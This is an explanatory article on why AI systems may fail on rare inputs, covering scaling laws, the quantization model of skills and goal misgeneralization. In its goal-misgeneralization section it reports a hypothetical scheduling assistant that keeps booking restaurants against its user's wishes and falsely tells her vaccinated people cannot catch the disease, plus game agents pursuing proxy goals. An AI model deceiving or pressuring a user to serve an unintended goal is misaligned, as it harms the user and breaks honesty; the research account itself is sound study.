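# Will AI systems keep failing on rare inputs? Long-tail models of skill and the evidence from larger models

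## Rare inputs, scaling laws and two ways of failing

In machine learning, the long-tail problem concerns inputs that were rare or absent in a system's training data. Modern AI systems learn from examples rather than from rules that programmers write. In the examples people can collect, a few kinds of situation appear constantly, while an enormous number of others appear rarely or never. A system in wide use will eventually encounter many of these uncommon situations, including some where mistakes do the most harm.

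### Loss is an average

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers run it on a batch of examples, measure the error of its outputs, called the *loss*, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each such adjustment is a training step. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 1 in 2, and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100.

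The figure that researchers report is the average of these losses over the distribution of examples, that is, over all kinds of input in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose inputs of kind k make up a fraction p_k of the total, and the model's typical loss on them is ℓ_k. Then

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

*Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper on how networks improve with size, expresses the avoidable part of the loss as a sum over separate patterns, each weighted by its frequency.

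Average loss can improve while rare cases stay bad, because rare cases carry little weight in the average. Suppose 99% of inputs are ordinary, with a loss of 2.0, and 1% are unusual, with a loss of 6.0. The average is 2.04. If a larger model lowers the ordinary loss to 1.8 and leaves the unusual loss unchanged, the average falls to 1.84. Even if the unusual loss rises from 6.0 to 8.0, the average still falls, to 1.86.

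Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact's expected contribution to parameter updates during training is proportional to how often it appears in the training text. Rare facts therefore contribute weakly and irregularly, and later updates from more common material can overwrite their effects.

In medical imaging, a good average score can hide weaker performance on a smaller group of patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The network's overall area under the ROC curve was 0.87. This is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.94 on the 80% of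 collapsed lungs in the test set that already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 on the untreated 20%, the patients whose lives were in danger.

Rarity was only part of the problem there, because the drain is also a conspicuous visual cue unrelated to the disease itself. Models also don't always do badly on small subsets. In a second set of X-rays, of limbs and joints, the same researchers found that images showing surgical hardware were among the easiest abnormal images to spot, even though they made up only 11% of them. An average score can hide a weak subset, and finding the weak ones requires scoring each subset separately.

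### Power laws and the long tail

Two quantities follow a *power law* when one is proportional to a fixed power of the other, as in y = c·x^(−a). Multiplying x by a given factor then always multiplies y by a fixed factor. With a = 0.5, quadrupling x halves y. Improvement along a power law never stops, but each further halving of y requires multiplying x by the same factor again, so the required increase in x soon becomes very large.

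A *Zipf distribution* is a power law for frequencies. If items are ranked from most common to rarest, an item's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^s, where s is often near 1. Words are the standard example. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of" for a little over 3.5%. The fit is approximate. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and one version passed a strict statistical test on more than 40% of them.

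The table below works out two Zipf distributions over a million kinds of item, with a "draw" meaning one item picked at random.

| Rank of the item | How often it turns up (s = 1) | Draws that land on something rarer still (s = 1) | The same share if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 14 draws | 93% | 39% |
| 10 | once in 140 | 80% | 5.8% |
| 100 | once in 1,400 | 64% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | once in 14,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
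| 10,000 | once in 140,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | once in 1.4 million | 16% | 0.0005% |

With an exponent of 1, a system that had mastered the thousand most common kinds of item would still meet an unmastered kind on 48% of draws (the row for rank 1,000), although each of those kinds turns up at most once in about 14,000 draws. This is a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. Going from a thousand mastered kinds to ten thousand lowers the 48% by 16 percentage points. Going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand lowers it by another 16, but takes ten times the effort if every kind is equally hard to learn. With an exponent of 2 the problem nearly vanishes, because fewer than one draw in a thousand falls outside the first thousand kinds. So the size of the problem depends heavily on the exponent, and on whether the things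 a system has to learn really are separate items like the rows of a table.

### What a scaling law states

A *neural scaling law* is a power law that relates a network's average loss to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of widely varying sizes and found that loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, when data and training time were plentiful. When data were the bottleneck, loss fell as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens. For training steps, they fitted the loss as the sum of a term that depends on model size and the extra loss from stopping early, which falls as S^(−0.76), where S is the number of steps.

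Each of these powers is a *scaling exponent*, and the exponents for parameters and data are small. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%. On this fit, halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

Loss cannot fall to zero, because no amount of knowledge settles exactly which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted more than 400 models with a formula that has a floor:

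L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor of the text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is for training on only D tokens. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its true size, so Kaplan's figures understate how fast the avoidable part of the loss shrinks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they reached beyond the computing budgets of the models used to fit it.

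A scaling law describes average loss, so it doesn't show which inputs improved. A 5% drop in loss could come from slightly better predictions on all inputs, or from complete success on a few more kinds of input and no change on the others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on the second possibility, in which many abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve.

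A smooth scaling curve is compatible with a long tail of separate skills but cannot by itself establish one, even though both are power laws. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives the scaling law from Zipf's law under explicit assumptions. But scaling laws can also arise without Zipf's law. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks to predict random walks on a randomly wired graph, where none of the frequencies follow a power law, and the loss still fell as a power law in parameters and data.

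### Three senses of "rare"

People call an input "rare" for at least three reasons, and they often switch from one to another when they argue about rare inputs. For example, an assistant might arrange a person's social life after learning the job from several years of restaurant bookings.

In the simplest sense, an input is rare if *the training data seldom contained it*. Perhaps only a handful of the past bookings were for guests who keep the fasting rules of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. Badhe and colleagues use "long-tail knowledge" in this sense, and include in it little-known people and places, specialist fields, and languages with little text online. In principle, one can count how often such inputs appear in the training data and add more of them.

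An input may also be *a new combination of familiar parts*. A user might ask for a table for fourteen, step-free access, no nuts in the kitchen and a start after ten at night. The assistant has handled each of these requirements hundreds of times, but never all four at once. Handling such combinations is usually called compositional generalization, which *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes as generalizing to unknown combinations of known concepts.

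*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) defines the idea precisely. Each task is a chain of k operations drawn from a set of n, with the output of one serving as the input of the next, so there are n^k possible chains. The network is trained on some of them and tested only on chains that were absent from training. With ten operations and chains of four, there are 10,000 chains, and each extra link multiplies the number by ten, so collecting an example of every chain quickly becomes impractical.

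A model can also be more or less familiar with the parts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) classifies new chains of operations by whether training covered all, some or none of the operations in them.

Finally, *the environment may have changed* since training. After a pandemic begins, for example, requests may read much as they did before, but most people no longer want dinner in a crowded room. In the simplest version of such a change, which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) notes that much research on the subject assumes this version. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review of skin imaging, describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's accuracy was 82.0% on images like those of a familiar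 benchmark and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of real clinics. Both figures are averages that count each diagnosis equally. The second set was particularly hard where it contained diagnoses missing from the training images, so it combined two senses of "rare", as is probably usual outside the laboratory.

*Off-distribution* describes inputs that appeared rarely or never in training, and it covers all three senses. Researchers more often write "out-of-distribution", which generally means data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Under that stricter usage, a disease that appears twice in a million training images is still in-distribution, although a network may do as badly on it as on a disease absent from the training data.

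The remedies differ too. More data of the same sort helps with rarely seen inputs, but it can cover only a sample of the new combinations, and preparing for a changed environment requires someone to anticipate the change. The number of training examples also means something different in each case. A new combination has no training examples even when each of its parts has thousands, and whether that matters depends on how the network represents the parts.

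### Incompetence and goal misgeneralization

A system can fail off-distribution in two different ways, and a scheduling assistant described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate both. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the assistant learns to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, and it books restaurants because Alice likes them. When the pandemic begins, Alice would rather meet by video.

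In one version, the assistant lacks the skill to do the task. It cannot set up a video call, sends invitations without a link, or reserves tables at places that have closed. This is *incompetence*, which researchers also call a capability failure.

In the other version, the assistant knows what a video call is, could arrange one, and has the information that Alice would prefer it, but it books the restaurant anyway. When Alice objects, it reminds her how much she has missed the curry there and, in the dialogue that Shah and colleagues imagine, falsely assures her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system behaves competently off-distribution but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend, even though training rewarded the intended one. Before the pandemic, "book restaurants" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings,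 so the training feedback was all correct but rewarded both goals equally.

For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing the corresponding task well, whatever goes on inside the network. A single bad outcome could often be either kind of failure. An assistant that books a table in the middle of a lockdown might be unable to do better, or it might be very good at booking tables. Shah and colleagues give a rough test for telling the two failures apart. If a little extra training or a better-worded instruction would quickly get the system to do the intended task well in the new setting, it already had the capability, and something else caused the failure.

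The difference affects how much harm can follow. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the failure in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They point out that incompetence risks only accidents, whereas a system that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results. The difference also affects what greater ability would fix. A more capable assistant would learn to send the video link, but it might also become more persuasive about the curry.

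Theories of the long tail apply most directly to failures of competence. The dispute is whether a system needs enough examples of each rare case to handle it, or whether competence on common inputs carries over to rare ones because the same rules govern both. A similar question applies to goals. It is whether a system that behaves as intended in common situations will also do so in rare ones, or whether its training has to include the situations where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different behavior.

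## The view that rare situations will stay unlearned

If a system needs separate examples of every kind of case, it will fail on the kinds missing from its training data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) takes one of the simplest possible learners, which can only memorize, and calculates how fast the share of missing cases shrinks as the training data grow. The more elaborate theory that followed replaces memorized items with skills but keeps most of the mathematics.

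### A learner that only memorizes

In Hutter's model, each input is an item from an infinite list, such as a word to classify, and each item has one fixed right answer. The learner stores every item it meets with its answer, and looks the answer up if the item appears again. It fails on any item it hasn't met before, because nothing it has stored about one item helps with another.

Write f_k for the frequency of item k and P for the number of training examples, the notation used in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025). The chance that item k was absent from all P examples is (1 − f_k)^P. The learner fails on item k only if k was absent from training and then turns up in the test, and the chance of both is f_k(1 − f_k)^P. The total error adds this up over all items:

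ε(P) = f₁(1 − f₁)^P + f₂(1 − f₂)^P + f₃(1 − f₃)^P + …

A learner's *unlearned mass* is the probability that a randomly drawn input needs something the learner has not learned. An item that makes up one in a thousand inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from the first thousand examples, but only a 0.7% chance of being absent from the first five thousand. So after P examples, the learner has learned nearly everything much more common than 1 in P and hardly anything much rarer. With more examples, it learns rarer items.

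How much error remains depends on how often the items not yet learned come up. If there are only a thousand items, all equally common, a learner that has seen ten thousand examples will meet an unfamiliar item about once in 22,000 draws. In this case the error falls exponentially with the number of examples and soon becomes negligible.

It falls far more slowly if the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, with f_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)) for some α above zero. (In the earlier table of Zipf distributions, s was 1 + α.) The frontier then sits at the rank K where f_K is about 1/P, so K grows as P^(1/(1+α)). The frequencies of all the items beyond rank K add up to something proportional to K^(−α). Putting the two together gives

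ε(P) ∝ P^(−α/(1+α))

which is a power law in the amount of data. With α = 1 the exponent is 1/2, so quadrupling the data halves the error. With α = 0.1 it is 1/11, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

When a model has a fixed, finite number of quantities to estimate, its error normally falls with an exponent of 1/2 or 1, because the estimates converge at that rate as samples accumulate. Measured exponents for neural networks are much smaller, often around 0.1 according to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Because of this gap, Hutter conjectured that any explanation of the small exponents has to assume data of unbounded complexity, where there is always more to learn.

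Even if that is right, what remains to be learned may not consist of separate items. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* also describes an influential rival theory, in which a network approximates a continuous function with finer and finer pieces. On that theory, the scaling exponent is small because the data vary along many dimensions, and a larger network is slightly more accurate everywhere, with no particular item missing.

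### From memorized items to skills

A lookup table is a poor model of a system that can add two numbers it has never seen together. For sums of any size, memorizing the answers is hopelessly inefficient, and a network does better to learn addition. Michaud and colleagues therefore took the *skill*, which they call a quantum (plural quanta), as the unit of learning. A skill might retrieve a fact or carry out a procedure, and it may serve a great many different inputs. Their quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

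1. Prediction breaks down into separate skills, each of which a network has either learned or not learned. The network's performance depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order. A larger network has simply got further down the same list.
3. The *use frequency* of a skill, the fraction of training examples on which it improves the prediction, follows a power law.

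The third hypothesis makes the use frequency of the kth skill

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose each input relies on one skill, and the loss on that input is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of a on the inputs they cover and b on the rest. The rest make up the unlearned mass, U_n = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …, so

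L_n = a + (b − a)·U_n

Replacing the sum with an integral gives U_n ≈ n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1)). The part of the loss that learning can remove is therefore proportional to the unlearned mass, and both fall as n^(−α). The curve looks smooth because each abrupt gain changes the average only slightly.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills learned, n, and the scaling exponent for parameters is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a threshold number of examples, τ, to acquire a skill. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k that use skill k, so the last skill learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and gives data an exponent of α/(α+1), the same as Hutter's. The data exponent is always smaller because each further skill is rarer. Learning twice as many skills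 takes twice the parameters but 2^(α+1) times the data.

Hutter's learner is roughly the special case where one example is enough. Requiring many examples makes the curve less noisy, because a single lucky draw no longer decides whether the network learns a skill. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the number of steps needed to learn skill k is proportional to 1/p_k.

### An experiment with 500 unrelated puzzles

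Michaud and colleagues built a task, multitask sparse parity, in which the first and third hypotheses hold by construction, and then checked whether networks learned the skills in the predicted order. Each input contains 100 random bits, and the network has to determine whether the sum of three of them is odd or even. The input also contains 500 control bits, only one of which is on at a time, that determine which three bits count. There are therefore 500 subtasks, each with its own randomly chosen trio, and learning one trio doesn't help the network find another.

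The subtask frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, using between 10,000 and 5 million training examples.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped steeply. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, learned more of the rare subtasks. The order was less regular when the researchers varied network size, perhaps because the networks' random starting parameters influenced which subtasks they learned.

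The measured exponents differed from the theory's predictions. A subtask ten times rarer should have taken ten times as many steps to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as many, so loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29. The exponent for data was also well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspected that they had stopped those runs too early. When they counted the subtasks that networks learned after the stopping point, the number grew with data about as predicted.

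The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce a scaling law when skills are unrelated. It cannot show whether the skills behind ordinary language are also unrelated, because its subtasks were unrelated by design.

Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in several sizes. For a few tokens, loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as it had for the parity subtasks. For most tokens, it fell gradually across several sizes. If the theory is right, predicting a typical token must depend on several skills that the models acquire at different sizes. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

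The researchers also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose losses depended on the parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for places where the text continues a numbered sequence, whatever the number. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 they expected from the scaling law. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the method returned 1.1 on the parity task, where the true exponent was 1.4.

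### How much scale it takes to halve the tail

Halving the unlearned mass requires multiplying the parameters by 2^(1/α) or the data by 2^((α+1)/α). Because α is in the denominator of both exponents, modest differences in α lead to very different forecasts.

Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia models, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose formula includes a minimum loss for the unpredictable part of the text, got 0.34. The table treats each figure as the true α.

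| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed to halve the unlearned mass | about 4,200 times as many | about 8 times as many |
| Data needed to halve it | about 8,500 times as much | about 15 times as much |
| Parameters needed to cut it to a tenth | about 1.1 trillion times as many | about 870 times as many |
| Unlearned mass after the first million skills | 30% | 0.8% |

With the smaller exponent, the pessimistic case is almost impossible to rebut, because making a model ten times larger would reduce the unlearned mass by only about a sixth. With the larger exponent, the same increase would more than halve it, and a few such increases would leave little of it.

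The two exponents can nevertheless describe similar losses over the range of sizes that researchers have tested. Shortly after Hoffmann and colleagues published their result, the LessWrong post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* pointed out that a pure power law with a small exponent and a steeper one with a large constant added look alike for a while, then diverge. Which one is right depends on how much of today's loss is that constant, the floor below which loss cannot fall. If most of it is, much of the reducible loss is already gone and the rest is shrinking fast, but if little of it is, a large tail remains and is shrinking slowly.

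Recent data have not settled the matter. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text and fitted several scaling laws to the same 20 results. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a parameter exponent of 0.52 and a loss floor of 2.1. A law derived from the quantization model gave an exponent α of 0.14 and a floor of 0.2. Halving the loss above the floor by adding parameters alone would take about 4 times as many parameters under the first law and well over 100 times as many under the second.

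The law from the quantization model fit better than the older formula, with about half the typical error and one fewer adjustable constant. Its advantage came from how it combines data and model size. In the older formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Xu and colleagues found that extra text helped large models more, as one would expect if small models lack the capacity for the additional skills. This supports the quantization model, though data and parameters could also limit each other under other theories. The models tested were also small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens of distinct text.

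### Any one rare skill, and all of them together

The quantization model implies that a network will learn any skill that appears in its data, however rare, if it gets enough data. People who argue from the long tail often say the opposite, that AI systems will never learn some particular rare thing. In the quantization model, a network learns skill k once its data reach τ/p_k examples, where τ is the number of examples needed per skill and p_k is the skill's use frequency. Suppose a developer trains on 10^13 tokens, treats each as an example, and needs 1,000 examples per skill. The network then learns every skill with a use frequency above 1 in 10^10. With ten times as much data, it would also learn skills ten times rarer.

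A developer who can name the missing skill doesn't have to wait for that. In this case a thousand well-chosen examples would be enough, and adding them to a corpus of ten trillion tokens costs almost nothing. So a list of things AI systems can't do today is weak evidence about what they won't be able to do next year, since listing the failures is the first step towards fixing them.

For both values of α, some amount of data will include enough examples of any given skill, but no amount will include enough of every skill. With α = 0.083, skills rarer than 1 in 10^10 would together still account for about 20% of all inputs. About half of that 20% would belong to skills at least 8,500 times rarer again, which is why halving it takes 8,500 times the data. With α = 0.34, the remaining share would be about 0.3%. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured τ for a large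 model, and inputs that draw on several skills at once don't fit this simple accounting.

More passes over the same text don't change this. Some developers already have more computing power than new text to use it on, and one response is to train on the same corpus many times. But in the law that Xu and colleagues took from a 2026 essay by Michaud, the number of skills an unlimited model can learn depends on the number of *distinct* tokens, so repeating a corpus doesn't make up for having too few examples of a skill.

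Repetition is still well worth doing. On 100 million distinct tokens, Xu and colleagues' largest model had a loss of 5.30 after one pass and 3.34 after sixteen passes with stronger safeguards against memorizing the text. The model evidently still had a great deal to learn from the corpus after one pass. Under the law, rereading cannot supply skills the corpus barely contains, but this is an assumption of the theory, because nobody in the study counted skills.

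A healthy scaling curve doesn't rule out gaps higher up the list either. A network could follow the predicted order but permanently miss one skill in every M, never learning skills M, 2M, 3M and so on. The frequencies of the missed skills would add up to exactly M^(−(α+1)), or about 0.7% of inputs if M is 100 and α is 0.083. As the network grew, it would keep learning 99 of every 100 new skills, so the rest of the unlearned mass would fall with the same exponent.

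If a model fails to learn some skills, the only sign in its scaling law can be a floor 0.7% higher, which a researcher fitting the law would attribute to the unpredictability of the text. Researchers therefore cannot use scaling laws to confirm that a model has mastered even the moderately common skills, and some of the gaps users encounter may have little to do with rarity.

### From a long tail to lasting brittleness

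A theory of average loss says little by itself about whether an AI system will be dependable at work. The pessimistic conclusion needs further premises. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Handling the world's situations takes a very large number of separate skills, and learning one does not supply another. *This comes from the quantization model.*
2. Training produces these skills in order of use frequency, so at any affordable scale the rarest are missing. *This also comes from the model.*
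3. The situations a system meets in use have a heavy tail, so the missing skills are needed fairly often in total. *The model assumes a heavy tail in the training data. Extending it to deployment is an addition.*
4. Failures in the tail are often costly. *This is an addition.*
5. The most valuable tasks are long and call on many skills, so a single gap can ruin the whole task. *This is an addition.*
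6. Systems built this way will therefore remain brittle, however large they become.

This view depends mostly on the assumption that skills are separate. If a rule learned from common cases also works for rare ones, the rare cases don't need their own examples, and the length of the tail no longer matters much. The parity networks learned skills roughly in order of frequency, though later experiments with other tasks have raised doubts about this pattern.

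Rare inputs can be less or more common in deployment than in the training data. A company that runs a model on one type of invoice avoids most of them. A public chatbot gets more of them, because people tend to ask it questions they couldn't answer more easily elsewhere, and anyone who wants to make it fail will look for unusual inputs.

Training does not account for how much harm a missing skill would do. A skill that would prevent a death once in a billion inputs has the same priority as one that places a comma correctly once in a billion. In the model, even a mild link between rarity and harm makes a large difference. If the harm from lacking skill k grows as k^γ, the expected harm from all unlearned skills falls as n^(−(α−γ)), which is slower than the unlearned mass. If γ is at least α, the expected harm is infinite however many skills the network has.

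With α = 0.083, the expected harm becomes infinite if a failure on a skill a thousand times further down the list does just 1.8 times as much harm. In reality, the list and the possible harm are both finite, so the total is too. But someone who cares about the worst accidents can reasonably regard the tail as the main problem even when the average loss looks excellent. However, no one seems to have shown that rarer failures are worse on average, and many inputs are rare because they don't matter to anybody.

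The point about long tasks depends on failures compounding across steps. If each step fails 0.1% of the time, failures are independent and a single failure ruins the task, then a 1,000-step task succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. The Interconnects blog post *metaphors for what scaling may solve* uses the same calculation to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Reducing the failure rate per step to 0.01% raises the success rate to 90%, which can turn an impossible benchmark task into a solved one. An improvement that hardly shows in the average loss can therefore make a system suddenly useful.

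The number of parameters needed for that improvement again depends on the exponent α. If the failure rate per step were proportional to the unlearned mass, cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% would take about 870 times as many parameters with α = 0.34, and more than a trillion times as many with α = 0.083.

Both assumptions in the calculation are open to challenge. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors raises its success rate from 37% to 90% without learning any new skills. The steps that need unlearned skills are also probably concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread at random. If one task in a thousand needs an unlearned skill at every step and the others never do, the average failure rate per step is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of tasks succeed. A given system's success rate lies somewhere between these extremes, and only repeated trials of actual agents can measure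 it.

### How practitioners make the argument

People who build or study AI products often reach a similar view without any theory of scaling. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision work on Tesla's driver-assistance system, describes the route from a demonstration to a product as a "march of nines", where each nine is a digit of reliability (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three). He says demos don't impress him because a product still has to work in the real world, with all the pockets of behaviour that need patching. His main example is self-driving cars, which gave convincing demonstrations long before anyone could deploy them widely. When he made the argument in 2025, he still thought the job was far from finished.

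Karpathy claims that each additional nine takes a constant amount of work. At least if "work" means something like engineers' time, this is more optimistic than the quantization model, in which each nine takes a constant *multiple* of the resources already used. The two accounts agree only if a fixed amount of work can keep producing such multiples, for instance because hardware and algorithms improve steadily. The difference may also come from the patching. Engineers who watch a deployed system fail can collect examples of exactly what it got wrong, which takes far fewer resources than enlarging the whole corpus until the missing cases turn up by chance.

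Karpathy still thinks such systems can be useful in the meantime. In a call centre, he expects AI to handle perhaps 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise several systems. A long tail is a much smaller obstacle to this arrangement than to full automation, provided the system can tell which calls to pass on.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) is more concerned with who has to do the patching. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observes that AI labs are trying to "bake in" skills one by one, and that a supply chain of companies builds practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, the labs are wasting their effort, and if they won't, AI that can do whatever people do is not close. He points out that human workers don't have to rehearse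 every piece of software they might someday use.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. One could train a model to recognize macrophages in the way this lab prepares its slides, and another for the lab's next small task, but doing so would never pay for itself. Most jobs contain a hundred such tasks a day, and they vary between workplaces and even from day to day.

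Under the quantization model, both people at that dinner were right. The researcher was talking about a skill that someone had just named, which is easy to add, while the biologist's job consists largely of skills that nobody has named. Patel adds that a skill stays unlearned when collecting the examples costs more than the skill is worth, even if the technical difficulty is trivial.

Patel considers the standard answer to this, which is that teaching a skill once, during training, may be more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but replies that people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company or context, and that no lab can teach those skills in advance. The labs' behaviour is weaker evidence for his wider conclusion than he suggests, since a company with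 customers would want its models to be good at Excel now even if it expected them to learn such skills unaided in two years.

This view rests on a more general claim that competence needs practice. Patel writes that people become more capable at almost anything mostly through experience in the relevant domain. The threshold τ in the quantization model expresses the same idea, since it is the number of times a network must encounter examples that require a skill before it learns that skill. The claim about practice is broader, though, because a surgeon's or a negotiator's practice includes acting and finding out what happened, whereas the examples in a text corpus are mostly records of what other people did. A model could therefore have had no practice, in this sense, with a situation that is common in its corpus.

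Patel thinks the obstacle is temporary. He expects AI with a human-like ability to learn within a decade or two, and imagines many copies doing different jobs and adding what they learn to a shared model. Each copy would add to the total experience, much as each example does for Hutter's learner, and Patel suspects that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but he doubts that consulting has so long a tail that the millionth would see something important that the others had missed.

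A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that a large group of AI agents might not need human-like learning. The group could notice which skills it lacked, build practice environments for them and retrain itself. Even if it needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies would be collecting that experience, so it might learn new jobs faster than people do. The commenter said this would not work for skills such as winning a war, because the group would have to send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars to practice.

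## The view that rare situations leave a model's goal undetermined

The quantization model alone predicts only that a network will be incompetent on rare inputs, because nothing in the theory implies that the network's errors would serve a goal. Predicting that a system will competently pursue the wrong goal requires two further premises.

### From a missing skill to a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough that the system's capabilities keep working in unfamiliar situations. Without that variety, a system tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail when anything changes. Second, there must be a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations. For the scheduling assistant, "book restaurants" was a proxy for "arrange what Alice prefers".

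A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal leads to a clearly worse result, judged by the intended goal, as booking a restaurant did once the pandemic began. If training contains few such situations, the feedback hardly favours one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a system might still learn the intended goal.

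A model can pursue a wrong goal competently in rare situations only if its capabilities carry over to them. This is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic argument about skills, which depends on skills being separate. Believing both means claiming that some things transfer (such as finding a way through an unfamiliar maze) while others don't (such as heading for the cheese when it isn't in its usual corner).

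In the skill model, going to the cheese wherever it lies would be another rare skill, and its frequency of use would be the share of situations that distinguish this goal from others. A network without that skill does what it learned from the common cases. Its behavior is confused if its other skills fail too, but looks purposeful if they still work. So finding that skills transfer well would ease the worry about incompetence and strengthen the case for worrying about goals.

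### Two early demonstrations

The first experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and training adjusts it towards actions that earn more reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its actions from what it observes. In these experiments, the policy was a neural network.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every training level. When they moved it to random places after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Although the training levels varied a great deal in layout, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in all of them.

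When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often, and a larger share reduced the misses further. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between zero and 2%.

Counting collected coins overstates how often an agent aims for them, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 randomized levels. But the study put the agent's advantage at 3.63%, which its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain.

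A proxy can survive training even if it is imperfect. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

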